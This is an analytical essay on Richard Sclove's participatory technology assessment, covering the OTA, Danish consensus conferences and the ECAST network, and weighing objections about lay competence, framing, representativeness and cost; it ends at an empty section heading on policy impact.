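# Criticisms of Richard Sclove's participatory technology assessment and his responses

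## What Sclove proposed and how a lay panel works

Participatory technology assessment (pTA) is a family of methods in which ordinary people learn about a technology, deliberate and give their judgment, usually to inform a legislature or government agency. Richard Sclove, one of its American pioneers, founded the Loka Institute, a nonprofit that advocates guiding research and technology by democratically chosen priorities. He argued for lay participation in his book *Democracy and Technology* (1995). In *Reinventing Technology Assessment* (2010), a report for the Woodrow Wilson International Center for Scholars, he proposed a national network to organize pTA.

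### Technology assessment and the OTA

Technology assessment studies a technology's wider effects on society to inform decisions about it. The case for doing it early is that indirect effects can matter more than the intended ones, and people often notice them only once the technology is hard to remove. Sclove's example is the private car, which brought Americans the mobility they expected but also suburban sprawl, daily traffic jams and tens of thousands of road deaths a year.

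The US Congress created the first national body for this work, the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), in 1972. For each study, the OTA assembled a team of expert analysts, who were advised by a group of other experts and stakeholders (organized groups with an interest in the outcome, such as companies, unions and campaigns). A review before publication kept the study nonpartisan. The office produced 20 to 30 assessments a year on an annual budget of about $31 million. By the time Congress closed it in 1995, several European parliaments were building their own agencies, partly on the OTA's example. Congress later gave some of the OTA's work to its auditor, the Government Accountability Office.

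Sclove calls the OTA's reports rigorous and good value, and cites one study that helped the government save more than $500 million. But he criticizes what the studies left out, starting with values. OTA analysts routinely judged technologies by their efficiency and their effects on economic growth, health, the environment and national security. These criteria reflect widely shared values, but the reports presented the results as if they were neutral. In a shorter article, *Reinventing Technology Assessment*, in Issues in Science and Technology, Sclove faulted the OTA for relying on values while "failing to explain that it was doing so", and for arbitrarily preferring some values over others. He asks why it looked at productivity but not at parenting, satisfaction at work or the power of corporations over their employees.

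The history of American sewage systems illustrates what he thinks such studies miss. In the late 19th century, American cities suffered typhoid epidemics from contaminated drinking water, and state governments responded by putting water and sewage under new regional authorities. Public health improved dramatically, and an assessment confined to health and expense would have found the change a success. But the change also moved decisions from town halls, where workers could get a hearing, to distant bodies that mostly wealthy interests had the means to influence. Sclove maintains that other arrangements available at the time would have cleaned the water without weakening local democracy in this way.

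The other gap was the absence of ordinary citizens. The OTA did consult stakeholders, but Sclove had already argued, in a 1995 essay for the Context Institute, that stakeholders cannot fill this gap. Industry, workers and environmentalists will speak for profits, jobs and ecology, but nobody is responsible for considering cultural effects, shifts in political power or the overall public good. In his view, convening experts who disagree with one another does not help either, because experts on a topic tend to share an interest in funding for their field and in few restrictions on it, and they are better educated and richer than the public.

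Sclove also suggests that technical experts unconsciously play down ethical questions because they have no special authority to defend on such questions. This is harder to establish. He sees a pattern in disputes over nuclear power, hazardous waste and genetic engineering, where officials reduced residents' worries to a number for physical risk. But officials would have done the same if they were simply following the statutes they worked under. Sclove concedes that some of the OTA's limits came from the way Congress framed its assignments.

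### A Danish consensus conference, step by step

Sclove's remedy drew on the Danish consensus conference, in which about 15 laypeople question experts in public and write a report. The Danish Board of Technology, an agency that served the Danish parliament, developed the procedure in the late 1980s. Sclove's account of it reflects an organizer's view, since Lars Klüver of the Board answered his questions and reviewed an earlier document.

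The Board starts by choosing a topic that worries the public, that parliament will soon have to deal with, and that combines ethical questions with disputed science and policy. The topic must be broader than the toxicity of a single chemical but narrower than a national environmental strategy. The Board then appoints a steering committee whose members have opposing interests, typically an academic scientist, an industry researcher, a trade unionist and someone from a public-interest group. It also appoints a project manager from its own staff.

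The Board recruits the lay panel by advertising in newspapers or writing to a random sample of residents. Volunteers reply with a one-page letter about their background and their reasons for wanting to take part. The Board then picks a group of volunteers that roughly matches the population demographically and whose members have no significant knowledge of the topic or particular interest in it. Past panels have included garbage collectors, homemakers, factory workers and university-educated professionals.

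The panel meets for a first preparatory weekend with a neutral facilitator. Its members discuss a background paper, which the Board has commissioned from an expert and the steering committee has screened, and begin to write the questions they want answered. The Board chooses expert witnesses to fit these questions. The witnesses include scientists and engineers, specialists in ethics or social science, and representatives of stakeholder groups such as unions and companies, who can testify but have no vote on the conclusions. On a second weekend the panel reads more and refines its questions. The Board then settles the list of witnesses and asks each for a short written and spoken answer in everyday language.

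In the version Sclove described in 2010, the public forum then runs for four days in the parliament building (his 1995 essay has three days). Journalists, members of parliament and other citizens can attend. On the first day, each expert speaks for 20 to 30 minutes and takes questions, and the panel then withdraws to discuss what it has heard. On the second day, the panel cross-examines the experts in public about gaps and contradictions in their testimony, and the experts then leave. The panel spends the rest of that day and all of the next writing its report, which sets out where members agree and where they still differ. Board staff help with typing and editing, but the panel controls the content. On the last morning, the experts may correct outright errors of fact but may not comment on the substance. The panel presents the report at a press conference directly afterwards.

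Lay panels can accept some uses of a technology and reject others, as one did at a 1992 conference on genetically engineered animals. The panel found it "entirely unacceptable" to engineer new kinds of pet, but ethical to use the same techniques to develop a treatment for human cancer. Its members feared that patents on animals would encourage people to treat animals purely as objects. They also worried that altered animals released into the wild could out-compete native species, though they saw no appreciable ecological danger in engineered cows kept behind a fence.

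The report is not binding. Parliament has sometimes used such reports, but Sclove states that they "are not intended to determine public policy". The Danish Board also uses them to inform wider discussion, and has followed them with leaflets, videos and local debates, including more than 600 debates on biotechnology.

Sclove also wants the panels to supplement expert analysis rather than replace it. Experts write the background papers and answer the panel's questions. The panel then gives its judgment and may suggest ideas for experts to develop. At a 2006 consensus conference in Boston on biomonitoring, the measurement of industrial chemicals in people's bodies, the lay panel suggested that the data could spur companies to develop safer chemicals. Sclove found the idea creative but undeveloped, and proposed that experts study it.

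### Why ask laypeople at all

Sclove defends participatory technology assessment on moral and empirical grounds. His moral argument is that citizens have a right to "direct participation or effective representation" in decisions about technology, because those decisions shape their lives much as laws do. If so, they have this right even where a lay panel decides no better than a committee of experts would. But in a country the size of the United States, almost nobody will ever sit on a panel. For nearly everyone, then, whether the right is fulfilled depends largely on how well the panel represents people who are not on it.

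Sclove also makes empirical claims, which, unlike his moral argument, can be checked against the record of actual panels. He says laypeople contribute things that expert studies lack. They speak more openly about right and wrong because they have no professional standing to lose, and they bring knowledge from daily life and particular places that analysts tend to omit or undervalue. He can cite the National Academy of Sciences' 2008 report on environmental decisions, which found that public engagement can be essential for "getting the science right". He also claims that early consultation prevents expensive controversy later and that a panel finishes sooner than the OTA did.

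### From the 2010 proposal to ECAST

In 2010 Sclove considered two ways to set up an American program. A unit inside Congress would have had stature and some automatic influence. But Congress knew almost nothing of pTA, and he expected the staff of any new office to avoid experiments because of what had happened to the old one. The alternative was a network outside government, which could work for federal agencies and states as well as Congress, choose its own topics and try out methods. Because it would be independent, however, no official would have to listen to it. He thought the network was more promising in the short run and that the two could coexist.

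He called the network Expert and Citizen Assessment of Science and Technology (ECAST). Policy institutes would provide access to decision-makers, universities would do research and evaluation, and science museums would provide the public setting. The founders were the Wilson Center, the Museum of Science in Boston, the Loka Institute, the citizen-science group ScienceCheerleader, and the Consortium for Science, Policy and Outcomes (CSPO), a research center at Arizona State University. According to ECAST's *History*, they introduced the network in April 2010 at the launch of Sclove's report and completed a first large project in 2012, the American part of a global consultation on biodiversity that the Danish Board organized.

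Its first independent project, done for NASA in 2014, was on how the agency should deal with asteroids. Others covered climate resilience, driverless cars, gene editing and research on deliberately altering the climate. Kaplan, Farooque and colleagues (2021), in *Designing Participatory Technology Assessments*, counted 40 deliberations in 18 US cities, with about 2,100 participants. They are ECAST members reporting on their own work, but a head count leaves little room for interpretation. They also report that the network had fully designed and scheduled five deliberations on nuclear waste for the Department of Energy when a change of administration led to the project's cancellation.

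Most of these events were not consensus conferences. CSPO's *Participatory Technology Assessment* describes a day-long forum of 80 to 100 people, seated at tables of six to eight with a trained facilitator. Participants receive a briefing packet beforehand, and in each session they watch a short video, discuss it, and complete a group exercise and an individual worksheet. The public has some say in the framing (the choice of questions, options and background information) because the organizers first hold focus groups, in which 10 to 15 people who have done little reading beforehand discuss their hopes and concerns. The organizers then combine what they hear with the views of experts and stakeholders.

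The ECAST format involves many more people in more places than the Danish model, but its participants lack two of the Danish panel's powers. Their questions do not determine which experts are called, and experts have a limited role, if any. Participants also do not spend two days writing a common report. Instead, the organizers collect worksheets, rankings and recordings and analyze them afterwards. A finding about 15 Danes who questioned experts over several days may therefore not hold for 80 Americans who met on a single Saturday, or vice versa.

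### ECAST in 2025 and 2026

The network is still active, though much of its recent work is done under CSPO's name. CSPO's *Reinventing Participatory Technology Assessment* (2024) reports that the network had involved more than 3,000 people in over thirty US cities by January 2024, and names its leaders as CSPO, the Boston museum and SciStarter, another citizen-science group. ECAST's own website had no new posts from March 2025 to October 2026, but in March 2026 CSPO and its partners published a report on forums in Boston and Vancouver about removing carbon dioxide from the air, according to CSPO's *From the Director*.

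The largest current project asks the public about science itself. According to *Forum Design Workshop Briefing Document* (Hostetler, Weller and colleagues, 2026), it launched in Washington in November 2025 and held focus groups in Boston, Phoenix and rural West Virginia the following May. Participants thought science was worth public money but had little confidence in the federal government's decisions about it. On October 3, 2026, the organizers held all-day forums with 77 people in Boston, 75 in Charleston, West Virginia, and 86 in Phoenix. CSPO's *American Science@250* lists the four main questions: which research should come first, who should carry it out, who should decide on the funding, and who should oversee the whole enterprise. CSPO plans to publish the final report in May 2027.

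The network has given artificial intelligence less attention than one might expect. CSPO's project list includes forums on driverless vehicles in 2018 and 2019 but no deliberation on AI policy. In October 2025, the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab held such a deliberation with 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado, who discussed proposals in a Colorado law on automated decision-making. The lab compared the results with control groups, as it reports in *A National Deliberation on AI Policies*.

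### Four objections

Critics have raised four main objections to programs of this kind, though many criticize lay panels in general without naming Sclove. They argue that laypeople lack the expertise to judge a complex technology and will tend to repeat whatever the organizers and witnesses tell them. They also argue that a few dozen volunteers cannot speak for a public of millions, and that governments rarely change a policy because a panel advised it. Finally, they object that the exercises are too slow to keep pace with new technology, or would hold it back if governments took them seriously.

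## Do lay panels know enough to judge technology?

The simpler of critics' two objections to the competence of lay panels is that laypeople cannot judge technical claims. Scientists train for years, and panelists chosen because they know little about gene editing will not catch up in two weekends. Such a panel could recommend banning something harmless or approving something dangerous. Evans and Plows argue for citizen panels in *Discriminating Citizens*, but insist that scientists know things most people do not and that adding public opinion to a debate does not guarantee a better decision.

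The other reason is that panelists get much of their knowledge of the topic from papers and witnesses that someone else selected. They may therefore repeat expert analysis in plainer words, or accept the experts' view of what the question is. Sclove concedes that laypeople often reach conclusions within the range of the testimony they have heard. Critics mostly direct both points at lay panels in general rather than at him.

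### Expert bias and the structure of a panel

Sclove replies that technology assessment is never purely technical. Assessors must decide which questions to ask and how to interpret ambiguous data, and those choices depend partly on values. Experts bring interests and outlooks that differ from the public's, even on a committee balanced between rivals. If such a committee has to write a joint report, its members will look for common ground in their professional habits and their wish to be influential. They will hide their values to appear objective, but those values will still shape the report.

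Sclove thinks that the format of a consensus conference produces whatever public spirit a panel shows. He does not claim that laypeople are wiser, and he does not share some enthusiasts' belief that ordinary people naturally seek the common good. Organizers bring together people of different backgrounds, and many of their personal peculiarities cancel out as they search for agreement. Organizers also treat the panelists with respect and ask them to report in public, which encourages them to act as citizens rather than as consumers or employees. He points out that a panel on human genetics can include an astrophysicist, who is not an expert in that field and may discuss ethics as freely as anyone else.

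Sclove's argument about expert bias is a good answer where the dispute is about values, but a weaker one where the panel has to decide a matter of fact. It doesn't show that laypeople can reliably judge, for example, the ecological risk of fenced-in engineered cows, which the 1992 Danish panel dismissed. The main protection against error is the experts' chance to correct the report before the panel presents it.

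Ordinary judgment helps somewhat with technical disputes. Evans and Plows observe that people can spot inconsistencies, notice who has an interest in a claim and question the credibility of evidence without understanding much of the science. But one of the conclusions they say people can reach this way, that the MMR vaccine (against measles, mumps and rubella) is dangerous, was false. Panelists may do better than a worried parent reading the news because they can question witnesses in person, but Sclove offers no test of whether they do.

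### Two comparisons with expert reports

Sclove offers two comparisons between lay and expert reports on the same subject. The first compares the OTA's 1988 study of mapping the human genome with the report of a 1989 Danish consensus conference. He argues that this choice, if it favors either side, favors the OTA, because its staff regarded the division responsible for the study as one of their best on social and ethical issues.

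The OTA's analysts noted that a full genetic map would bring the idea of genetic normalcy closer, but added only that "concepts of what is normal will always be influenced by cultural variations." The Danish panelists recalled the eugenics programs of the 1930s and warned against a view of humanity in which people aspire to be perfect. They feared that parents might one day abort a fetus for being color-blind or left-handed. Fourteen of the 15 members asked for a law against screening for such conditions in most circumstances.

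The two groups also differed over money. The OTA's analysts thought the core issue was how to divide resources between genome research and other biology. The panelists supported basic genetics too, but they wanted more research on how environment and inheritance interact and on the social consequences of science. They also complained that many proven ways of protecting health were going unused. Social and ethical concerns appear on almost every page of the panelists' report. The OTA's 218-page report confined them to an 11-page chapter and included none of that chapter's substantive ideas in the executive summary, generally the only part that members of Congress or their staff read.

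Sclove grants that the OTA report had far more technical detail and analytical depth. Some of the contrast may come from the kind of document each group was writing. Danish panel reports are typically 15 to 30 pages long, and one theme can more easily dominate a short report than a long one. The Danish Board also picks topics that raise ethical questions, so its panelists know it wants their views on ethics. Sclove does not ask whether a fetal test could predict left-handedness, which a technical reviewer would have wanted to know.

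The second comparison tests whether Danish culture explains the result. In 2006 a committee of the National Research Council (NRC), which advises the US government on science, reported on biomonitoring, and so did the 15-person Boston panel. The gap was narrower this time. The NRC experts raised ethical issues throughout, which Sclove suggests may be because some worked in public health. But on several hard questions they recommended further research or left the judgment to others, whereas the Boston panelists gave an opinion. The panelists wanted action to reduce exposure to a chemical if its level in people's bodies was rising, even when its health effects were uncertain. They also warned against letting industry dominate the boards that oversee biomonitoring. The NRC committee was more concerned with how to inform people without alarming them.

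According to Sclove, the Boston panel also made two proposals that experts had apparently not made before. One was a law to keep biomonitoring results from reaching employers and insurers as part of a person's medical history without written consent. The other was to use the data to spur safer chemicals, which academic researchers later judged "novel and important." These proposals are his best evidence that panels can do more than repeat what they hear, although the first was new in applying a familiar principle, consent before sharing medical data, to biomonitoring.

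Both comparisons rest on Sclove's own reading, as he acknowledges when he invites readers to consult the originals. They suggest that the lay panels discussed ethics more widely and took firmer positions. They do not show that the panels had their facts right or made better judgments, and Sclove does not claim the latter. He also notes that the Boston panelists tended to identify with individuals and poor communities rather than with companies or government. He treats this as sensitivity to unequal power, but a critic could call it the panelists' own bias.

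Thomas Burke, a public health professor at Johns Hopkins University who chaired the NRC study, told the closing session in Boston that the panel had shown "that the public can really understand the issues," to the surprise of some scientists. His praise carries some weight because he led the expert committee. But he also sat on the Boston conference's steering committee, so he had helped to oversee the event he was praising, and the two reports did not come from entirely separate groups.

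### Local knowledge and the Berger Inquiry

Sclove also argues that laypeople know things that experts miss. His main example is the Berger Inquiry, which the Canadian government set up in the 1970s under a judge, Thomas Berger, to examine a gas pipeline that energy companies wanted to build through the northern wilderness. Alongside formal hearings for experts, Berger held informal ones in 35 remote towns and settlements, where his staff recorded testimony from nearly 1,000 Inuit and other Indigenous people.

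Some of this testimony was highly technical. Sclove quotes a member of the inquiry's staff who recalled that the final report drew on Inuit hunters as well as biologists to describe how vulnerable the Beaufort Sea was. Residents also helped the staff better understand oil spills and how ice scours the seabed. Expert witnesses tended to treat the pipeline as a single project, but local people insisted that it would probably lead to more industry.

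The inquiry is good evidence that people without credentials can improve on expert analysis, but poor evidence that lay panels can. Evans and Plows discuss similar cases, in which sheep farmers and AIDS activists successfully challenged scientists, and argue that these people were unrecognized experts. The same description fits the hunters, who knew the Beaufort Sea from long experience. Lay panelists have usually just learned about their topic from a briefing. The organizers of a consensus conference would probably have kept the hunters off the panel because they knew the subject and had a stake in the decision. The hunters could have testified as witnesses, but other people would have made the judgment.

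### Who frames the question

Even a capable panel may be answering a question someone else chose. Marris and Joly note in *Between Consensus and Citizens* that in the Danish model, a management committee defines the subject and gives the panel a list of experts to choose from.

In the first American consensus conference, a 1997 panel on telecommunications that Sclove initiated, a small group had a large role in informing the panelists. Guston (1998) reports in *Evaluating the Impact of the First U.S. Citizens' Panel* that the organizers commissioned the main background article from a magazine editor. The steering committee, on which Sclove sat, reviewed the article and suggested other readings. Six of the committee's 12 members were also among the 16 experts who testified. The panelists did choose the subtopics and request the information they wanted. But many experts could not stay for the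 whole event, largely because the organizers had too little money to pay them to stay, and the full cross-examination the organizers had planned did not take place.

Levidow (2009), in *Democratizing Agri-Biotechnology?*, studied exercises that European governments sponsored on genetically modified crops, and argues that framing can settle much of the outcome in advance. His clearest case is a German exercise from 1991–92 on crops engineered to survive weedkillers. The fifty or so participants were experts and stakeholders rather than a lay panel. The organizers asked them to assess the crops' risks and benefits, and refused when environmental groups wanted to compare the crops with other ways of controlling weeds. Critics then had to prove that the crops were risky, while supporters who failed to prove a benefit lost nothing, because benefits had no bearing on whether regulators would allow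 the crops. The environmental groups withdrew before the end. The coordinator objected that taking part meant accepting scientific judgment on matters of fact, but the dispute was largely about which facts were relevant.

France held a lay panel on genetically modified crops in 1998. The steering committee chose the experts who would brief the panel or testify, and all of them were scientists. The panelists still challenged the experts' claims in public. They warned that multinational companies could threaten farmers' independence and that modified rapeseed could spread out of control, and some wanted a moratorium until the government had met certain conditions. They also asked for public funding of crop biotechnology, and Levidow infers that they had accepted the government's view that France was falling behind. But they may simply have found that view convincing, and their report alone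 is not enough to tell which explanation is right.

Levidow judges Denmark more favorably. A 1999 panel there went beyond product safety and asked for measures to stop monopolies from controlling modified products. Danish panels also met during a wide public debate, which parliament had supported by funding environmental groups and unions. Across his cases, he concludes that the exercises helped people hold governments to account for how they regulated the crops, but not for the decision to develop them.

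In *Why do we still need participatory technology assessment?*, Hennen (2012) defends the method against one criticism, that experts distort the authentic views of laypeople. He thinks this misunderstands both roles. People are laypeople only in relation to experts, so a lay view untouched by expert knowledge would be the view of someone who knew nothing about the subject. A panel is supposed to produce an informed opinion, and members who drop a belief after hearing the evidence are not necessarily under anyone's control.

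Hennen also cites a study of seven citizen panels on genetically modified food, all of which wanted tighter regulation than representatives of science and industry did. The panelists were clearly not repeating the dominant expert view, though they may have been echoing more cautious witnesses. Hennen accepts that a narrow question can exclude some arguments, and that organizers who need a presentable report may tidy up the discussion, but he attributes such failures to poor management rather than to the method. This defense could excuse almost any failure unless someone can identify poor management independently of its results.

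### How ECAST frames a problem

ECAST changed its procedure partly because of such criticism. In its 2014 project for NASA, participants compared two ways of capturing an asteroid, and Kaplan and colleagues admit that the framing was narrow and reflected the agency's priorities. In 2017, ECAST tried starting with the public's concerns. It worked with the Kettering Foundation, which studies ways to strengthen democracy, to discuss driverless cars with 23 people in Baltimore and in Cumberland, a small city in rural Maryland. The first meeting covered participants' hopes and concerns for transportation and automation in general, and the second introduced expert concerns that nobody had mentioned. Participants raised many of the issues in the academic literature without help, added some new ones and ranked them differently from the experts.

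ECAST's problem-framing phase now begins with two-stage focus groups like these. Experts and stakeholders then meet to consider what the focus groups said, what participants will need to know and which questions would benefit from public discussion. The organizers run a small trial, and a committee of experts with differing views reviews the materials.

ECAST has also let participants reject a technology outright, an option it introduced in a project on solar radiation management (cooling the earth by reflecting more sunlight into space). Harvard scientists had asked for a forum on an experiment they were planning. Kaplan and colleagues write that they were wary of helping to win acceptance for a contested project, so they designed a broader forum that included opponents' views.

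These changes address much of the German environmental groups' complaint. People who begin by talking about transportation can propose better buses, which may never come up if the first question is about driverless cars. But the organizers still choose the topic and decide how to combine what they hear. Kaplan and colleagues acknowledge that any briefing will influence participants to some extent. As a check, they compare the forum's results with the focus groups' views, and observers note how participants use the briefing materials. However, ECAST carries out these checks on its own work. A stronger test would give similar groups differently framed materials and compare their conclusions.

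### What participants learn

Most of the evidence that panelists learn enough to judge a technology comes from people close to the exercises. Hennen cites four evaluations as evidence that laypeople can deal rationally with expert knowledge and use it to support their own positions, but he describes this research as largely self-reflection by organizers and the researchers who took part. Guston, who was outside the organizing team, evaluated the 1997 panel and looked for learning, among other effects. He interviewed participants and others by telephone, which can record what people think they learned but not whether they got it right.

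Before and after a forum, ECAST surveys participants about what they know and whether they think their attitudes have changed. Kaplan and colleagues also report that discussion was high-quality even on very technical topics, and that participants often referred to the briefing materials. They may have understood the materials or just been repeating them.

Changes of opinion are easier to measure than learning. In 2008, 74 people in six states took part in a forum on using technology to enhance human abilities. Sclove reports that, over a month of reading, online sessions with experts and discussion, the share who expected the benefits to exceed the risks fell from 82 to 66 percent. Some participants evidently changed their minds, but the figures do not measure how well they understood the science.

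## Can a small panel represent the public?

Even a panel that understands a technology well may reach a view that few other people would share. A small group can contain an unusual mix of people by chance, or the people who agree to take part can differ from those who do not. A larger panel makes a chance imbalance less likely but does not correct for this self-selection.

### What 15 people can show

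Suppose organizers could draw 15 people at random from the population, and all of them came. On a question that splits the public evenly, the panel's result would have a 95 percent margin of error of about 25 percentage points. About three in ten such panels would split 10 to 5 or more unevenly. A group that makes up a tenth of the population would have about a one-in-five chance of having nobody on the panel (0.9¹⁵ ≈ 0.21).

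Organizers can prevent that last problem by choosing people to fit demographic quotas. Sclove says they normally use age, geography, socioeconomic status, education, gender and race, and he cites a suggestion that American panels should also balance political parties. But a quota guarantees a match only on the traits it covers, and a person chosen to fill it may not be typical of their group in other ways.

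Self-selection is harder to fix. When the Danish Board recruits by post, it writes to about 2,000 people and typically gets 100 to 200 replies, so at least nine in ten do not volunteer. If half the public distrusts a technology, and distrustful people are twice as likely as others to volunteer, two thirds of the volunteers will be distrustful. If organizers then pick a panel from these volunteers without asking about attitudes, two thirds of its members will, on average, be distrustful too, whether it has 15 members or 1,500, although the larger panel would make this wrong figure look more precise.

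### Sclove's replies

In his 1995 essay for the Context Institute, Sclove conceded that 15 people would be "a feeble statistical sample" of the United States. But he replied that panels only advise, and that hearing from 15 varied citizens would be much better than the usual practice of hearing from none. For especially important issues, he suggested convening several small panels or a single larger one. He also thought organizers should pay participants, because Americans differ so much in wealth and have so little free time.

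This is a good answer to the fear that a panel would replace a vote, but a less convincing one to the worry that a panel might mislead. Legislators who hear from 15 unrepresentative citizens may think they have heard from the public, when without a panel they would at least know they had not.

By 2010 Sclove had added the qualification that accurate representation matters more when a panel is meant to shape policy more directly. The original Danish conferences were mainly meant to stimulate public debate, and a reasonably diverse group might be enough for that. But he wanted American panels to inform Congress and federal agencies, so by his own standard they need to be more representative than the Danish ones.

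Sclove's 2010 report is also inconsistent about self-selection. In the chapter that answers objections, he writes that participants in a consensus conference "do not self-select" and that organizers choose them at random to match the population's demographic profile. But when he describes the Danish procedure, he calls them volunteers and says they are not a random sample, since each was literate and motivated enough to answer an invitation or advertisement.

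The two passages can be partly reconciled. In the first, Sclove contrasted panels with the town hall meetings on health care in August 2009, where talk show hosts and websites had mobilized many of the people who came to shout. Organizers of a consensus conference choose from the volunteers and can turn campaigners away. This makes it hard for an interest group to pack a panel, but people still decide for themselves whether to apply.

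### Who came to the National Citizens' Technology Forum

The National Citizens' Technology Forum, held in 2008 on human enhancement, is a useful test because researchers compared its participants with the public. It was the first national pTA exercise in the United States. The National Science Foundation paid for it, according to the organizers' report, *National Citizens' Technology Forum* (Hamlett, Cobb and Guston, 2008). Guston, who had evaluated the 1997 panel from outside, helped organize this forum.

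The forum had sites in New Hampshire, Georgia, Wisconsin, Colorado, Arizona and California. Participants received a 61-page background document and met at their own site for one weekend at the start of March and another at the end. In between, they joined nine two-hour online sessions, where they typed questions to experts and compared concerns with participants at the other sites. The group at each site then wrote a separate set of recommendations.

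*Imagining Ordinary Citizens?* (Powell, Colin and colleagues, 2010) examined who took part in the forum. The study is only partly independent, because three of its five authors had worked on the project and the other two were outside observers. The organizers advertised in newspapers and offered $500 to people who completed the forum, which took more than 40 hours. They chose 86 of 352 applicants, and 74 finished.

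The participants roughly matched the country in age, gender and race, although the share of Hispanics was half the national figure. They were more likely than other Americans to have attended graduate school and to be liberals or Democrats. Their median income was in the $50,000–70,000 bracket, compared with a national median of about $46,000. Applicants from minority groups also tended to have higher incomes, so a racial quota would not have brought in many poorer people.

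The participants were also unusually interested in the subject. On a scale of 0 to 10, they rated personal interest in the technologies above 8 as a reason for joining. About 80 percent of Americans had heard little or nothing about nanotechnology, compared with 40 percent of participants in Madison, Wisconsin, and 62 percent of those at the other sites. The more interested participants also tended to have more trust in professors, business people and scientists in industry. Powell and colleagues suggest that such people will view new technology more favorably than the public does. They may be right. The highly educated Madison group did end up more hopeful than the others, but it had only 14 members by then.

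The organizers meant to exclude anyone who worked for or had invested in a company involved with the technologies, or who was active in a group that had taken a position on them. But 14 of the people they chose said they worked for such a company.

Powell and colleagues also question such exclusions, which are common in these forums. Environmental activists, for example, may be best able to challenge industry's paid professionals. Kaplan and colleagues defend ECAST's similar policy, arguing that advocates can already make their views known through lobbying and public comments, and might dominate the discussion. This is reasonable if a panel's purpose is to add voices that officials seldom hear. But such a panel represents people without a stake in the issue rather than the public as a whole.

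The share of panelists who were "at least somewhat certain" that the benefits exceeded the risks fell from 82 to 66 percent, according to *Study shows increased education on nanotech, human enhancement increases public concerns* (2008). Because the panel's membership was skewed, neither figure is a reliable estimate of what Americans thought, or of what they would think after a month of study.

The wording of the question mattered too. Powell and colleagues also report answers to a question that let people say they had no opinion. Outside Madison, the share who thought the benefits were greater rose from 23 to 43 percent, but the share who thought the risks were greater rose from 3 to 33 percent, as most of those without an opinion formed one. Among people who had an opinion, the share who thought the benefits were greater fell from about 55 to 45 percent. The answers to both questions therefore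 suggest growing caution. But 71 people answered the second question beforehand and only 54 afterwards, so dropouts may explain some of the change.

All six sites had significant concerns about how well government would regulate enhancement, and five gave the treatment of disease priority over enhancement research. This agreement supports Sclove's idea of using several panels, because six groups are less likely than one to reach a conclusion by chance. But the panels had read the same briefing and talked to one another online, and the organizers had recruited them in much the same way. Using several panels can reduce the effect of chance, but it won't correct a bias in who volunteers, because every panel will share it.

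*The U.S. National Citizens' Technology Forum on Human Enhancement* points out that the forum had no formal link to policymakers' decisions. By Sclove's standard, this made the skew less serious than it would be on a panel asked to guide a law.

### Size, depth and cost

Sclove accepts that a larger group can represent a country more fully, but says it generally costs more and deliberates less well. His cost estimates, in 2009 dollars, illustrate this trade-off. They include one for Tomorrow's Europe, a deliberative poll. Deliberative polls bring together a statistically representative sample of a few hundred people to discuss an issue.

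| Exercise | Participants | Length | Total cost | Cost per participant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical European consensus conference | 16 | 7–8 days | $290,000 | $18,000 |
| National Citizens' Technology Forum (2008) | 74 | 6 days, plus nine online sessions | $500,000 | $6,700 |
| Tomorrow's Europe (2007) | 362 | 3 days | $2.2 million | $6,000 |
| World Wide Views on Global Warming (2009) | 4,000 | 1 day | $3.5 million | $900 |

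A consensus conference costs 20 times as much per person as World Wide Views did, mostly because it lasts longer. Per person per day, it costs less than three times as much. World Wide Views also relied heavily on volunteer labor. The extra days give participants time to study the subject and a say in framing the questions. Sclove makes this point about a one-day meeting on health care in California, which involved more than 3,500 people and cost roughly $4.5 million but could not offer the same depth.

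Some critics object that panels are too expensive to use often. Sclove estimates that a consensus conference with 24 people in the United States would cost between $400,000 and $800,000, because of the long distances and the cost of reaching the media. He replies that an OTA study cost $700,000 to $1.4 million, and that major decisions about technology often involve billions of dollars of investment, so a panel that improved such a decision even slightly would be worth the money.

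The comparison with the OTA is less helpful than it looks. Sclove wants panels to supplement expert studies, so a government would have to pay for both. The dollar savings he cites also came from OTA studies, not panels.

Sclove also argues that the spread of pTA abroad suggests other countries find it worth paying for. But according to an endnote in the same report, the Danish Board had not held a consensus conference since 2005. Parliament had cut its budget, and the Board found the conferences too expensive. It still sought public participation, and in 2008 it organized four meetings of 200 people each on the future of health care. If the agency that developed consensus conferences could not afford to keep holding them, the objection about cost has some force, at least against the most thorough kind of panel.

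### How ECAST recruits

Kaplan and colleagues report that ECAST recruits participants for its forums through email lists, social and traditional media, partner institutions and in-person canvassing, and usually pays them $100. Recruiters use census data as a guide and look for variety in age, ethnicity, education and traits relevant to the topic, such as how people usually got around for the forums on driverless cars.

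The network adopted some of these practices after its 2012 project on biodiversity, when its members concluded that they needed to screen applicants, pay them and work with community organizations. They now consider payment critical to getting a diverse group. That supports Sclove's 1995 advice, though the $500 offered in 2008 did not prevent a skew toward richer, more educated people.

Kaplan and colleagues do not claim that their participants are statistically representative, and they do not extrapolate from them to the wider population. They want to include people from each demographic group to bring a range of perspectives to the forum. This is sensible for discovering what concerns people have and why, since a concern can be important even if only one table of participants raises it. But this approach is not enough to show how many people in the wider population share a concern. If 70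 percent of a forum prefers one option, the same share of the city may not.

A description of how ECAST recruits participants does not show how closely they match their cities. Email lists and partner institutions may reach people who already follow science, and checking participants against census targets for age or ethnicity would not reveal this. ECAST compiles a profile of the participants at each site. A fair test would compare those profiles with the local population on interest in science and trust in government, as well as the usual demographic traits.

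### Representation without resemblance

Even if a panel of 15 people matched the public perfectly at the start, it would differ from the public by the end, because its members would have spent days studying a subject that most people have not studied. At best, their report shows what the public might think if it had done the same.

Legislators do not closely resemble their voters, but they represent them because the voters chose them and can remove them. In *Can technologies represent their publics?*, Brown (2007) calls this the formal mode of representation, which rests on authorization beforehand and accountability afterwards. He is writing about technologies and the experts who design them, not lay panels. For example, professional certification authorizes engineers, and ethics boards and public oversight committees help hold them to account. Citizens can then trust experts most of the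 time and still impose sanctions when something goes wrong.

On this view, a lay panel could gain some standing if a legislature commissioned it, set its task and approved how its members were chosen. The Danish Board's panels had a similar arrangement, since the Board served parliament. Accountability is harder to arrange. Danish panelists have to present their conclusions in public, but voters cannot remove them, and the panel disbands when the conference ends. At an ECAST forum, the organizers write the report, so they are easier to hold to account than the participants.

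Brown thinks formal procedures are not enough, because representatives could be properly authorized and accountable and still ignore the interests of the people they represent. He argues that a democracy needs several kinds of representation, including resemblance, but that no single institution has to provide them all. This argument makes it easier to defend a small panel that advises an elected legislature, because the legislature supplies the authority the panel lacks. It gives less support to an independent network that chooses its own topics, as Sclove proposed, because no elected body has asked for the network's advice.

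## Do the panels affect policy, and are they fast enough?

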